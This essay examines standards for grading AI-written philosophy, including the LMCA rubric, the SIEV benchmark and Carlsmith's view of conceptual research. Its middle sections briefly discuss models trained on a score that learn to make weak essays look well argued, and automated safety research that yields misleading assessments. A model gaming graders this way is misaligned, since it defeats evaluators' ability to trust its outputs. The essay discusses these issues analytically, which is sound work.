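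According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, critics of views like Pereboom's also worry about what would happen to relationships, morality and the law if people stopped believing in moral responsibility. These questions are important, but under the rubric a critique of the bare claim "nobody is morally responsible" would get a centrality of 0 for raising them. LMCA raters are right to separate whether the claim is true from what would follow from believing it. An editor choosing essays about responsibility would presumably want some on each question.

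Originality is missing from the table because LMCA raters deliberately ignore whether an objection is familiar. That is sensible for a single critique but not for a large batch. If a model gave the same good objection in a hundred essays, every essay would get the same good score.

Language models seem to repeat themselves in something like this way. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared human contributions to 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by models from five companies on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models wrote that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop chasing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same, while others wrote about religious purification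 or how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

Asking the models for varied essays helped, but a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct human arguments. No human writer had made many of its additional arguments. Some of the gap must come from the comparison itself, because the newspaper invited its contributors and presumably wanted them to disagree, while in the basic test each model saw only the question. Unique arguments can also be bad. But Kim and colleagues report that evaluators of human preference favored common arguments, which could make the repetition worse. A grader could measure repetition by scoring sets of essays as well as single ones, and giving credit for the number of different good arguments in each set.

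### A test built on dialectic

Under all the tests so far, a response succeeds when it defeats something or gets something right. Dialectic is an older model of reasoning, in which people make progress by working through a conflict between two views to a third that keeps something from both. Writers often attribute the formula of thesis, antithesis and synthesis to Hegel, but historians of philosophy usually trace it to Fichte.

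Abbasloo (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, built a test called SIEV around this sequence. It has three stages:

1. The model answers a question and explains its reasoning. This is the thesis.
2. Another copy of the model has to challenge the answer and propose a different one, even if it thinks the answer is correct. This is the antithesis.
3. The first copy reads the challenge and updates its answer. This is the synthesis.

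SIEV has no questions of its own. Abbasloo, a researcher at Microsoft, used two existing sets, GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The main measure is the share of syntheses that are correct. A second measure, the dialectic score, lowers this share if the model rarely produced an antithesis that differed from its thesis:

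dialectic score = synthesis score × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of questions with real opposition)

For example, GPT-5-nano got 84.4% of its syntheses right but produced a differing antithesis for only 15.5% of questions, so its dialectic score is 84.4 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.155) = 63.0. The table gives results on the mathematics problems for four of the 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Thesis correct | Synthesis correct | Real opposition | Dialectic score |
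|---|---|---|---|---|
| O3 | 97.1% | 93.6% | 95.5% | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 77.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.8% | 84.4% | 15.5% | 63.0 |
| GPT-5-chat | 96.4% | 56.2% | 85.2% | 53.7 |

The models scored almost the same when they answered once, but after hearing an objection, GPT-5-chat's score fell by 40 points while O3's hardly changed. Every model's average score fell after the exchange on both question sets. GPT-5's synthesis score on the mathematics problems was 5.4 to 14 points higher when a different model wrote the antithesis. Abbasloo takes these results as evidence that high scores on ordinary benchmarks can hide fragile reasoning.

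They show that some models give up correct answers too easily, but it is less clear that they measure dialectic. When a model gets 96% of sums right, an antithesis that disagrees with its first answer will nearly always be wrong. The best response is to reject it, since a wrong answer to a sum contains nothing worth keeping. If GPT-5-chat had ignored every challenge and repeated its first answer, its dialectic score would have been 96.4 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.852) = 92.1, almost level with O3. That would have moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to second place. The prompt for the last stage also tells the model to "update your answer", which some models may have taken as an instruction to change it.

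Keeping the first answer does cost marks when that answer is wrong. In one physics question, GPT-5 started with a wrong answer, read an antithesis with the right one, and kept its own. A few models improved on some MMLU subjects. At synthesis, several models did much worse on contested subjects such as Moral Disputes than on mathematics. But every question has an answer key, even those about morality, so a model that found something worth keeping in both answers would get no credit unless it chose the right letter.

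SIEV therefore avoids one limit of the LMCA rubric, since a model can do well without refuting a position. It shares the rubric's other limits because it works only where somebody already knows the answer. Abbasloo acknowledges that the test doesn't judge how good an antithesis is, and that human experts may be needed to decide whether a synthesis shows real insight.

Strawson's lecture would make a good test case for those experts because it is a synthesis in almost exactly this sense. He calls it a move towards reconciliation. The optimist keeps the claim that blame doesn't depend on the falsity of determinism, but has to admit that usefulness doesn't fully account for blame. The pessimist keeps the claim that the optimist has left out something vital, but gives up the metaphysics. Raters could score a synthesis by listing the strongest point on each side and checking whether it survives.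 Strawson would do well on that scoring, while a model that chose a midpoint between two views without understanding either would do badly. The raters would first have to agree on the strongest points, which takes much the same judgment as rating a critique for centrality and strength.

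## Whether the standard is justified or only easy to check

A rubric that misses Strawson's best idea may still be good, depending on what its users take a high mark for argument to show about an AI-written essay. They could treat the standard as a minimum that all good philosophy meets, along with plenty of dull philosophy. They could treat it as an indicator, so that work that scores higher tends to be better, with exceptions. Or they could treat it as a definition, so that being good philosophy means scoring well on it.

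These claims need different evidence. One good work that fails the standard refutes the claim that meeting it is a minimum requirement. The same work is little evidence against using the standard as an indicator, just as one healthy person with a high temperature doesn't discredit thermometers. But an indicator needs support from some other way of telling which work is good. The claim that the standard defines good work is false if two works get the same score and one is plainly better.

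### Testing the three readings

The claim that the standard defines good philosophy is the easiest to reject. The following argument meets all four of the standard's demands: "Nothing is red all over and green all over at once; this pen is red all over; so it isn't green all over." It is valid and clear, its premises are explicit, and nobody is likely to produce a counterexample, but it isn't worth anyone's time. A defender can add that good philosophy must also be important, but importance is then a fifth criterion, so the original four don't define quality. Few graders would say outright that the four criteria define quality, but a ranking of models encourages that view because readers see one number and no list of what it leaves out.

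The standard is more popular as a minimum requirement. The University of Arizona, for example, treats much of it as what a competent student paper must do. But not all good philosophy seems to meet it. A careful LMCA rater could score Strawson's lecture at 0, and Thane Ruthenis's essay won AI Impacts' second-largest prize even though its conclusions didn't follow. The usual defence is that an expert could reconstruct the arguments in such work. That makes the minimum very weak, because a patient expert can find an argument in almost anything, including one paragraph of Nietzsche. A grader has to choose between a strict minimum that good work sometimes fails and a lax one that screens out very little.

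A modest version of the standard, which doesn't require validity or numbered premises, seems defensible. A reader should be able to work out, with reasonable effort, what the text claims or implies and what would count against it. Strawson's writing meets this standard, and so do explanations like Nozick's of how something is possible, because a critic can try to show that the explanation doesn't work. A page of impressive sentences that fits every view doesn't meet it.

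Whether good argument analysis indicates good philosophy is harder to test, because the test needs a separate judgment of quality. The AI Impacts contest provides a little evidence, since its judges used broader questions. They gave first prize to an essay that kept answering the reader's objections and second prize to one that didn't, which is consistent with a weak connection but shows little else. The connection is still plausible for human writers. Building a careful argument takes work and some grasp of the subject, so people who can do it usually have other philosophical virtues.

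That reason may not hold for a language model, especially one trained on the score. Suppose 30 of 100 human essays are good, and 24 of those get a high mark for argument, as do 14 of the other 70. A high mark then raises the chance that an essay is good from 30% to 63% (24 out of 38). Now suppose a model writes good essays just as often but has learned to make weak ones look well argued. If 24 of its 30 good essays and 56 of its 70 weak ones get high marks, the chance that a high-scoring essay is good is 24 out of 80, or 30%, the same as without the score.

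The numbers are made up, but they show why an indicator that works in a classroom needs to be rechecked on AI essays, and again after each round of training.

### The case that the standard is merely convenient

People measure what they can check, and developers then train models on the measurements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* for February to March 2026, which Cooper and colleagues cite, calls the problems that AI agents handle exceptionally well "hill-climbable", meaning that progress is easy to verify and an agent can easily try many approaches. Philosophy meets the second condition very well, since a model can write a hundred objections to utilitarianism in minutes, but it doesn't meet the first, because an expert needs several minutes to check each objection. A model judge can grade them faster, but a high grade shows only that the judge favors an objection, not that the objection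 is good.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains why philosophy is in this position. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Sometimes they only check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, which for him includes mathematics, they can examine experiments, predictions and proofs. In conceptual research, as with LMCA's conceptual questions, they can only think and argue. He counts philosophy, futurism and some political debate as clear examples. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it isn't an example because physicists could test its predictions.

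Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, and he points to persistent disagreement, much worse than in the empirical sciences. But he also notes that a developer who wants a model to write philosophy as well as the best humans only needs to know which work is top quality. Like Pryor, he thinks philosophers agree about that more often than they agree about the answers to philosophical questions. He still sees the remaining disagreement as a reason for pessimism.

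The four demands fall in different places on Carlsmith's map. Once an argument is in logical notation, checking its validity is mathematics, and software can do it. Checking whether the premises are on the page mostly takes careful reading. Clarity is harder to judge, because a reader with the wrong background may find a clear text obscure. Deciding whether a counterexample succeeds is a small piece of conceptual research. The first two checks are the easiest to automate and give the most consistent results, so anyone who automates the standard will be tempted to give them more weight. The LMCA team avoided this by starting its overall rating from how much a critique refutes, which is among the hardest things to judge.

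Convenience alone is no objection to a standard, since doctors use thermometers partly because they are convenient. The worry is that the convenient parts gradually replace the rest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" in research, which have no clear evaluation criteria and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding how to spread effort across research directions, which includes judging whether each direction is worth pursuing. Contest judges ask almost the same thing when they ask whether an essay's question is important. Adding graders would cancel out random errors, but it can't remove systematic ones, which the graders all tend to make.

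### The case for the standard

Defenders can point out that the standard catches mistakes that readers with opposing moral views can agree on, such as the reasoning of the donor in Singer's paper who concludes that nobody has to give more than £5. That agreement is valuable in a field where readers disagree about so much else, and it explains why journals and teachers were using the standard long before anyone wanted to automate it.

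In *Must do better* (2006), Timothy Williamson makes the best-known case for raising the standard. He argues that philosophers know more about truth and realism than they did forty years earlier because they learned to state their ideas with great logical precision. He wants them to take mathematics as their main model and to reflect openly on which constraints a theory should satisfy. According to The Conversation, he complains that much philosophy is vague, impatient and careless about details, and that some of it escapes refutation through "pretentiousness, allusiveness, gnomic concision, or winning informality". He would accept a little boredom in return for patience and precision.

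Williamson also defends shared constraints on political grounds. Without public criteria, he argues, whether an argument wins acceptance depends on the say-so of charismatic people, and students can't become independent of their teachers because they can't reliably learn the standards their teachers apply. This supports using rubrics, even crude ones. A student who loses 15 marks for an unstated premise can challenge the marker more easily than one who is told the essay lacks depth.

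His most interesting claim is that a small difference in how carefully people apply standards can decide whether a debate converges or diverges. A simple calculation, which isn't his, shows how. Suppose each mistaken argument that philosophers accept leads them, on average, to accept *r* more in the next round, and that the old mistakes drop out. After *n* rounds, 100 mistakes become 100 × *r*ⁿ, which after 50 rounds is about 8 if *r* is 0.95 and about 1,150 if *r* is 1.05. Slightly better checking could therefore be enough to make a field's mistakes shrink instead of grow. But nobody has measured *r* for philosophy, and careful people can also build long, tidy chains of argument on a false assumption they all share.

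Others accept the demand for rigor but don't rank it above every other standard. The abstract of the talk *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025) describes Williamson's method as preferring precision and rigor to depth and profundity, using formal models where possible, and accepting constraints from other disciplines. The speaker appreciates much in this method as "one fruitful way" to pursue philosophical questions. A grader who shared this view could reward rigor and still have no reason to score every essay by it.

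Analytic philosophers don't always meet the standard themselves. In Daily Nous' *A Call for Higher Standards in Philosophy*, the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright says that the profession teaches undergraduates to argue strictly and then regularly fails to do it. He wants stricter standards partly because they would put philosophers in a better position to hold other people to account. His complaint slightly supports the defence of the standard, because if published philosophers often fall short of it, it isn't just a description of what they already do.

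The standard should also help graders detect fluent nonsense, which matters more when a machine can write fluently about anything. Experts who applied the LMCA rubric recognized many empty critiques as empty. But the Qwen judge badly overrated such critiques before its training, so this benefit depends on the grader.

### Does one good use justify a general standard?

Checking an argument that an AI system is safe is probably the standard's best use. Bowkis and colleagues worry that automated alignment research could produce safety assessments that are compelling and catastrophically misleading, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Part of the trouble is that nobody can measure the alignment of a very advanced system directly. Developers can't put it in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they study stand-ins such as honesty. A safety argument might then go like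 this:

1. The model was honest in every test.
2. (Unstated.) A model that is honest in every test will be honest after deployment, when it could do serious damage.
3. Therefore, the model will be honest after deployment.

Argument analysis is very good at finding line 2, which stops readers from overlooking it. It can't establish whether the line is true, but a developer who has to defend it in public may look for better evidence.

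It doesn't follow that every philosophical essay should face the same test, because the costs of a mistake differ. Let *p* be the probability that a piece of work is good, *a* the cost of accepting it if it is bad, and *b* the cost of rejecting it if it is good. Accepting makes sense when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, which simplifies to:

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If wrongly trusting a safety argument is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, a reader should accept it only when it has more than a 99% chance of being sound. For an essay prize, wrongly rejecting an essay may be the worse mistake, because a poor essay wastes an afternoon while a rejected new idea may stay neglected. If wrongly rejecting an essay is three times as bad as wrongly accepting one, a 25% chance that the essay is good is enough to accept it.

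A strict minimum is reasonable for safety arguments but a bad policy for a prize, even if the graders are equally skilled in both. Helping with AI risk is a good reason to build the LMCA rubric, as its defenders say, but it doesn't justify treating the rubric's scores as a measure of philosophy in general. The purpose of grading also affects how much weight each part of the rubric deserves. A safety reviewer can ignore originality, because an old objection that refutes a safety argument is as useful as a new one.

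### Agreement among people with the same training

A critic can object that raters with the same training, such as LMCA's, will agree whether or not they are right.

The reply is that agreement between raters still matters. If their errors are independent, the correlation between one rater's scores and the true quality is the square root of the correlation between two raters' scores. Two raters who correlate at 0.72 would each correlate with the true quality at about 0.85. Raters who can't agree therefore can't be measuring quality well, and high agreement removes one reason to distrust their scores.

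The formula assumes that the raters are independent, which the critic denies. If two raters share a taste for crisp refutations, part of their 0.72 reflects that taste, and 0.85 is only an upper limit.

Evidence from outside the group would help. Carlsmith suggests planting mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who can't spot them, and testing whether help from AI systems makes those people better judges. The same material could test human graders, just as critiques with one broken step could test the Qwen judge. Because the researcher knows where the mistakes are, the test would show whether scores track errors, the part of quality that the standard is best suited to measure. It couldn't show whether graders recognize a good question, because nobody knows how to insert one deliberately.

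### Do counterexamples rest on shaky intuitions?

The standard gets most of its critical power from its demand that arguments handle counterexamples, but Edouard Machery, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks philosophers should mostly stop relying on imagined cases. He summarizes his 2017 book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* in a Brains Blog post of the same name. When experimental philosophers give such cases to ordinary people, the verdicts often differ between groups or change with the order or wording of the cases. For example, verdicts on trolley cases vary with the order in which people read them, and verdicts on the Gödel case vary across cultures. The Gödel case asks whom people would be talking about when they say "Gödel" if an unknown man had proved the famous theorem and Gödel had taken his manuscript.

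One of his arguments comes out roughly like this:

1. Most of the cases that experimenters have studied elicit unreliable judgments.
2. If so, most philosophical cases probably do.
3. When most judgments of some kind are probably unreliable, we should suspend judgment, except about those we know to be exceptions.
4. Therefore, philosophers should suspend judgment about an imagined case unless they know that it elicits reliable judgments.

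Machery adds a dilemma about people who give different verdicts on a case. If they really disagree, they are equally well placed to judge, and each should suspend judgment. If they only mean different things by a word such as "knowledge", philosophers have no good reason to study their own meaning rather than someone else's. Either way, a grader has trouble justifying full marks for a counterexample on the grounds that it seems decisive to her.

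He thinks the trouble is with the cases, which are strange and separate features that normally go together. Lisa's hundreds of ponds, Professor Plum's neuroscientists and the person whose government removed their legs are all like this. He doesn't think people are bad at telling right from wrong, or knowledge from ignorance, in everyday life.

Line 1 is open to question. Machery concedes that the effects are rarely very large, though he says they can combine. He also concedes that the Gettier case seems to elicit the same verdict in different groups. (In one such case, someone reads the right time off a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and justified, yet most people deny that she knows the time.) Line 2 generalizes from cases that experimenters chose, presumably often because philosophers already disagreed about them. Verdicts on such cases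 may be less stable than verdicts on the average example in a journal article.

Joshua Knobe, a philosopher and psychologist at Yale, reads the same body of research differently. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, he accepts that early studies seemed to show instability but argues that two decades of data now point the other way. Machery and Stephen Stich answered with a list of 90 studies, covering more than 75,000 participants, that report demographic differences. Knobe replied, as Downes quotes him, that many of these studies concern personality or cognitive style instead of culture, age or gender. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, he finds a good deal of robustness even in the studies that do find differences. If 85% of one group and 75% of another accept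 a verdict, the difference can be statistically significant even though large majorities of both groups agree.

This is of limited help to a grader. If personality and cognitive style affect verdicts, three examiners from the same culture can still disagree about a counterexample for reasons unrelated to its quality.

A stable intuition can also be false. In a discussion on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe gives the example of moral luck. Suppose two people drive home equally drunk, and only one hits a child. Many of us think that the driver who hit nobody deserves relatively little blame, that the other deserves a lot, and that the difference in outcome can't by itself affect how much blame anyone deserves. Knobe has all three intuitions and finds each of them completely stable, but they can't all be right. A critic could use any one of them in a counterexample to a theory built on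 the other two, and a panel of raters might give every such critic high marks. Like agreement among raters, the stability of an intuition makes a verdict repeatable without making it correct.

Herman Cappelen, one of the judges of the AI Philosophy Competition, has a more radical reply. In *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012) he argues that philosophers don't rely on intuitions as evidence. When they present an imagined case they usually give reasons for their verdict, and "intuitively" is often just a hedge. If he is right, Machery's experiments don't test what philosophers rely on, because they survey gut reactions rather than reasons.

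Cappelen's view fits the argument-analysis standard surprisingly well. A grader who demands explicit premises can ask the critic to state the reason for a verdict and then grade that reason. That would have helped in the case of the missing legs, where the critic relied on readers finding the contrast odd. But it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the critic eventually has no further reason to offer, as in the Professor Plum case.

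The standard remains in use despite the dispute, but graders could score this demand differently. They could each write down their own verdict on a case before reading the critic's, then report how many of them agreed with the critic. For example, a strength score of 0.7 would come with a note that two of five raters did not have the reaction the critique depends on.

### A standard that hasn't produced agreement

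Philosophers have argued carefully for a long time and still disagree about the main questions. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 59% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% towards libertarianism and 11% towards no free will. The main theories of ethics each had the support of about a third of respondents. Most respondents agreed on some questions. For example, about 80% accepted that there is an external world that we know something about. Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, concludes that these disagreements will never produce a set of truths that the discipline can agree on. He says that theories keep returning after somebody has supposedly refuted them.

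In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers argues that there has been some progress, but no large collective convergence on the truth about the big questions. He thinks philosophical arguments tend to produce sophisticated disagreement, because people who dislike the conclusion reject one of the premises.

They can do so without being unreasonable, because a valid argument guarantees only that the uncertainty of the conclusion is no greater than the uncertainties of the premises added together. Singer's argument, as reconstructed earlier, has three premises. A reader who is 90% sure of each has doubts that add up to 30%, so she must be at least 70% sure that we ought to send money to aid agencies. If she is only two-thirds sure of each, her doubts add up to 100%, and the argument doesn't require her to have any confidence in the conclusion. A valid argument from premises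 that nearly everyone finds quite plausible can therefore leave everyone's view of the conclusion unchanged. Adding premises to make an argument more explicit can weaken the guarantee further, unless each added premise was already a hidden source of doubt.

One reply is that questions stop counting as philosophical once they are settled. A commenter on Kaufman's post points out that people once counted questions about atoms, the nature of motion and the beginning of the universe as philosophical, and that we have made enormous progress on them. Williamson (2024) notes that until the eighteenth century "natural philosophy" included the inquiries we now call physics. This explains why today's philosophical questions look so unsettled. But argument analysis gets little credit for the progress, since much of it came from experiments and mathematics.

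Another commenter, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggests counting a different kind of result, namely which versions of a theory fail and why. Philosophers may not know which theory of mind is right, but they know that behaviorism has trouble with Hilary Putnam's imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become extremely good at finding such failures, since much of the work consists of trying one objection after another.

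The best answer to the objection seems to be that the standard is well suited to results like these. Lack of convergence would be a serious problem if a high score were supposed to mean that the conclusion is probably true, but it is a smaller one if the score means that the argument adds to the range of positions and arguments worth considering. People also disagree about what belongs in that range, however. Kaufman calls functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, a dead letter that AI enthusiasts have revived. Another commenter answers that it was the most popular view of the mind in the PhilPapers survey.

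### Work that the norms shut out

The objections so far concern whether the standard is accurate, but Kristie Dotson asks whom it leaves out. Her paper *How Is This Paper Philosophy?* (2012) begins with a college counselor who told her sister that philosophy "is not for black women". Dotson argues that professional philosophy in the United States shows signs of a "culture of justification", in which people must show that their work fits accepted norms before colleagues will take it seriously, and everyone presumes that the norms are common to all philosophers and relevant to all philosophical work. Speakers usually face this demand after a talk, when someone asks the question in her title.

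She distinguishes two ways this shuts people out. In the first, which she calls exceptionalism, work meets the norms and still gets no hearing because the people who apply them favor certain groups. She cites Joseph Prabhu, who observes that Indian, Chinese and Islamic thinkers address the same fundamental questions systematically, so American departments can't be ignoring them on philosophical grounds. In the second, which she calls a sense of incongruence, people don't accept the norms. Gayle Salamon, for instance, describes leaving philosophy for English partly because colleagues wanted her to justify teaching queer theory by standards that queer theory is meant to question.

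Exceptionalism and a sense of incongruence need different remedies. A grader can reduce exceptionalism by hiding authors' names and applying the written criteria to everyone. For this purpose, an explicit rubric is better than a professor's instinct. Dotson doubts that applying the norms better is enough, since much of the bias is unconscious, and she objects that the work of reforming them falls mostly on the people they exclude. Applying the rubric more strictly makes things worse for someone with a sense of incongruence.

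The logician Graham Priest agrees with much of this and adds the example of paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. *In the Same Way That This One Is* (Priest 2012) reports that computer scientists and mathematicians accept these logics, while most philosophers ignored, dismissed or ridiculed them. The logics are as explicit and formally careful as anyone could ask, so philosophers who professed the standard excluded them without applying it.

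But Priest won't give up critique, which he regards as a defining feature of philosophy. He says a view proves itself when people test it against others, and that this needn't be hostile or take any one form. Plato, Hume, Nietzsche and Derrida criticized ideas in radically different ways, and he accepts any cogent way. Dotson (2012), in *Well, Yes and No*, answers that requiring even this of every paper would be unfair, because it would exclude philosophers inspired by the poet Audre Lorde, who thought people went wrong when they saw living only as a set of problems to solve. Dotson instead proposes what she calls a standard for standards, under which reviewers should choose criteria that suit the issue in hand, and recognize more than one canon and more than one way to validate work.

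Priest's position is more useful to a grader, since a reader who can't question a text has little basis for a mark. But even if he is right, that does little to justify the argument-analysis standard, because argument analysis is only one of the many forms of critique he allows. He names Nietzsche as a legitimate critic, yet Nietzsche's section on punishment scores close to 0 as an LMCA critique of the position about free will.

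Dotson's proposal still leaves room for judging quality. She says that a bad short story is still a short story, and that norms remain useful for telling good work from bad within an inquiry. Graders of AI essays could apply her test to their rubrics. The LMCA rubric passes if its users present it as a way to rate refutations of a stated position, but fails if they use it for everything a model writes about philosophy. The danger is greater with machine judges, because a model trained on one group's ratings will apply that group's norms to every text it grades, and the writer can't ask it to explain its judgment.

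### Could anyone grade understanding?

Some philosophers hold that philosophy aims more at understanding than at collecting true claims. A commenter on Kaufman's post, for example, thinks there may be value in philosophers coming to understand something by working it out themselves, alone or with others.

If so, a grader who looks only at the text faces an obstacle, because a text can't itself understand anything, as people and perhaps some AI systems can. It is at most evidence that its writer understood something, or a means of helping its reader understand. In an exam room, the argument-analysis standard is a reasonable guide to the writer's understanding, because a student who reconstructs an argument well has probably understood it. The inference is weaker for a language model, which may have been trained on many reconstructions of the same famous argument. A grader would do better to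 ask follow-up questions, for example by changing one premise and asking which later steps still follow.

Testing what a text does for readers is more work but seems possible. Suppose a researcher gives Strawson's lecture to one group of students, a numbered reconstruction of it to a second and an AI-written essay on the same topic to a third. A week later, the students get cases that none of the texts mentions, such as a woman who insults a friend under the influence of a new medicine, and explain whether resentment would be appropriate and why. Graders then mark the explanations without knowing which text each student read. If the readers of one text do consistently better, that text has probably taught them something they can use.

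The researcher should also ask the students how well they think they understood, because fluent prose can make readers feel they understand when they don't. A gap between that feeling and the test results would be worth knowing about, particularly for AI essays. The weak point is that someone must still mark the explanations, probably for whether they are clear and well reasoned. The marker would then be using argument analysis again, but to judge what readers can do with an idea instead of how the essay presented it.

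### What a high score entitles a grader to say

If the standard is treated as a minimum, a passing grade means that the essay is clear enough to criticize and that its argument has no obvious fault of the kinds the rubric covers. This is useful to know because much machine-written text fails, but it doesn't show that the essay is good. If an essay gets a low score on a strict rubric but the writer seems to be doing something the rubric doesn't cover, the grader has reason to read it again.

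Under the indicator reading, the grader may say that a high-scoring essay is more likely to be good than a low-scoring one, provided that somebody has recently compared scores with independent judgments of work by the same kind of writer. A comparison on student papers doesn't justify that claim about a model's essays. A comparison on essays by last year's model may not justify it for this year's, particularly if the developer trained the new model on the scores.

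However carefully the raters were trained, the pen argument shows that the grader can't just call the essay good philosophy and stop there, as the definition would allow. Anyone who wants to call it good philosophy has to read it and defend that verdict in their own name, including the judgment that the question was worth asking.
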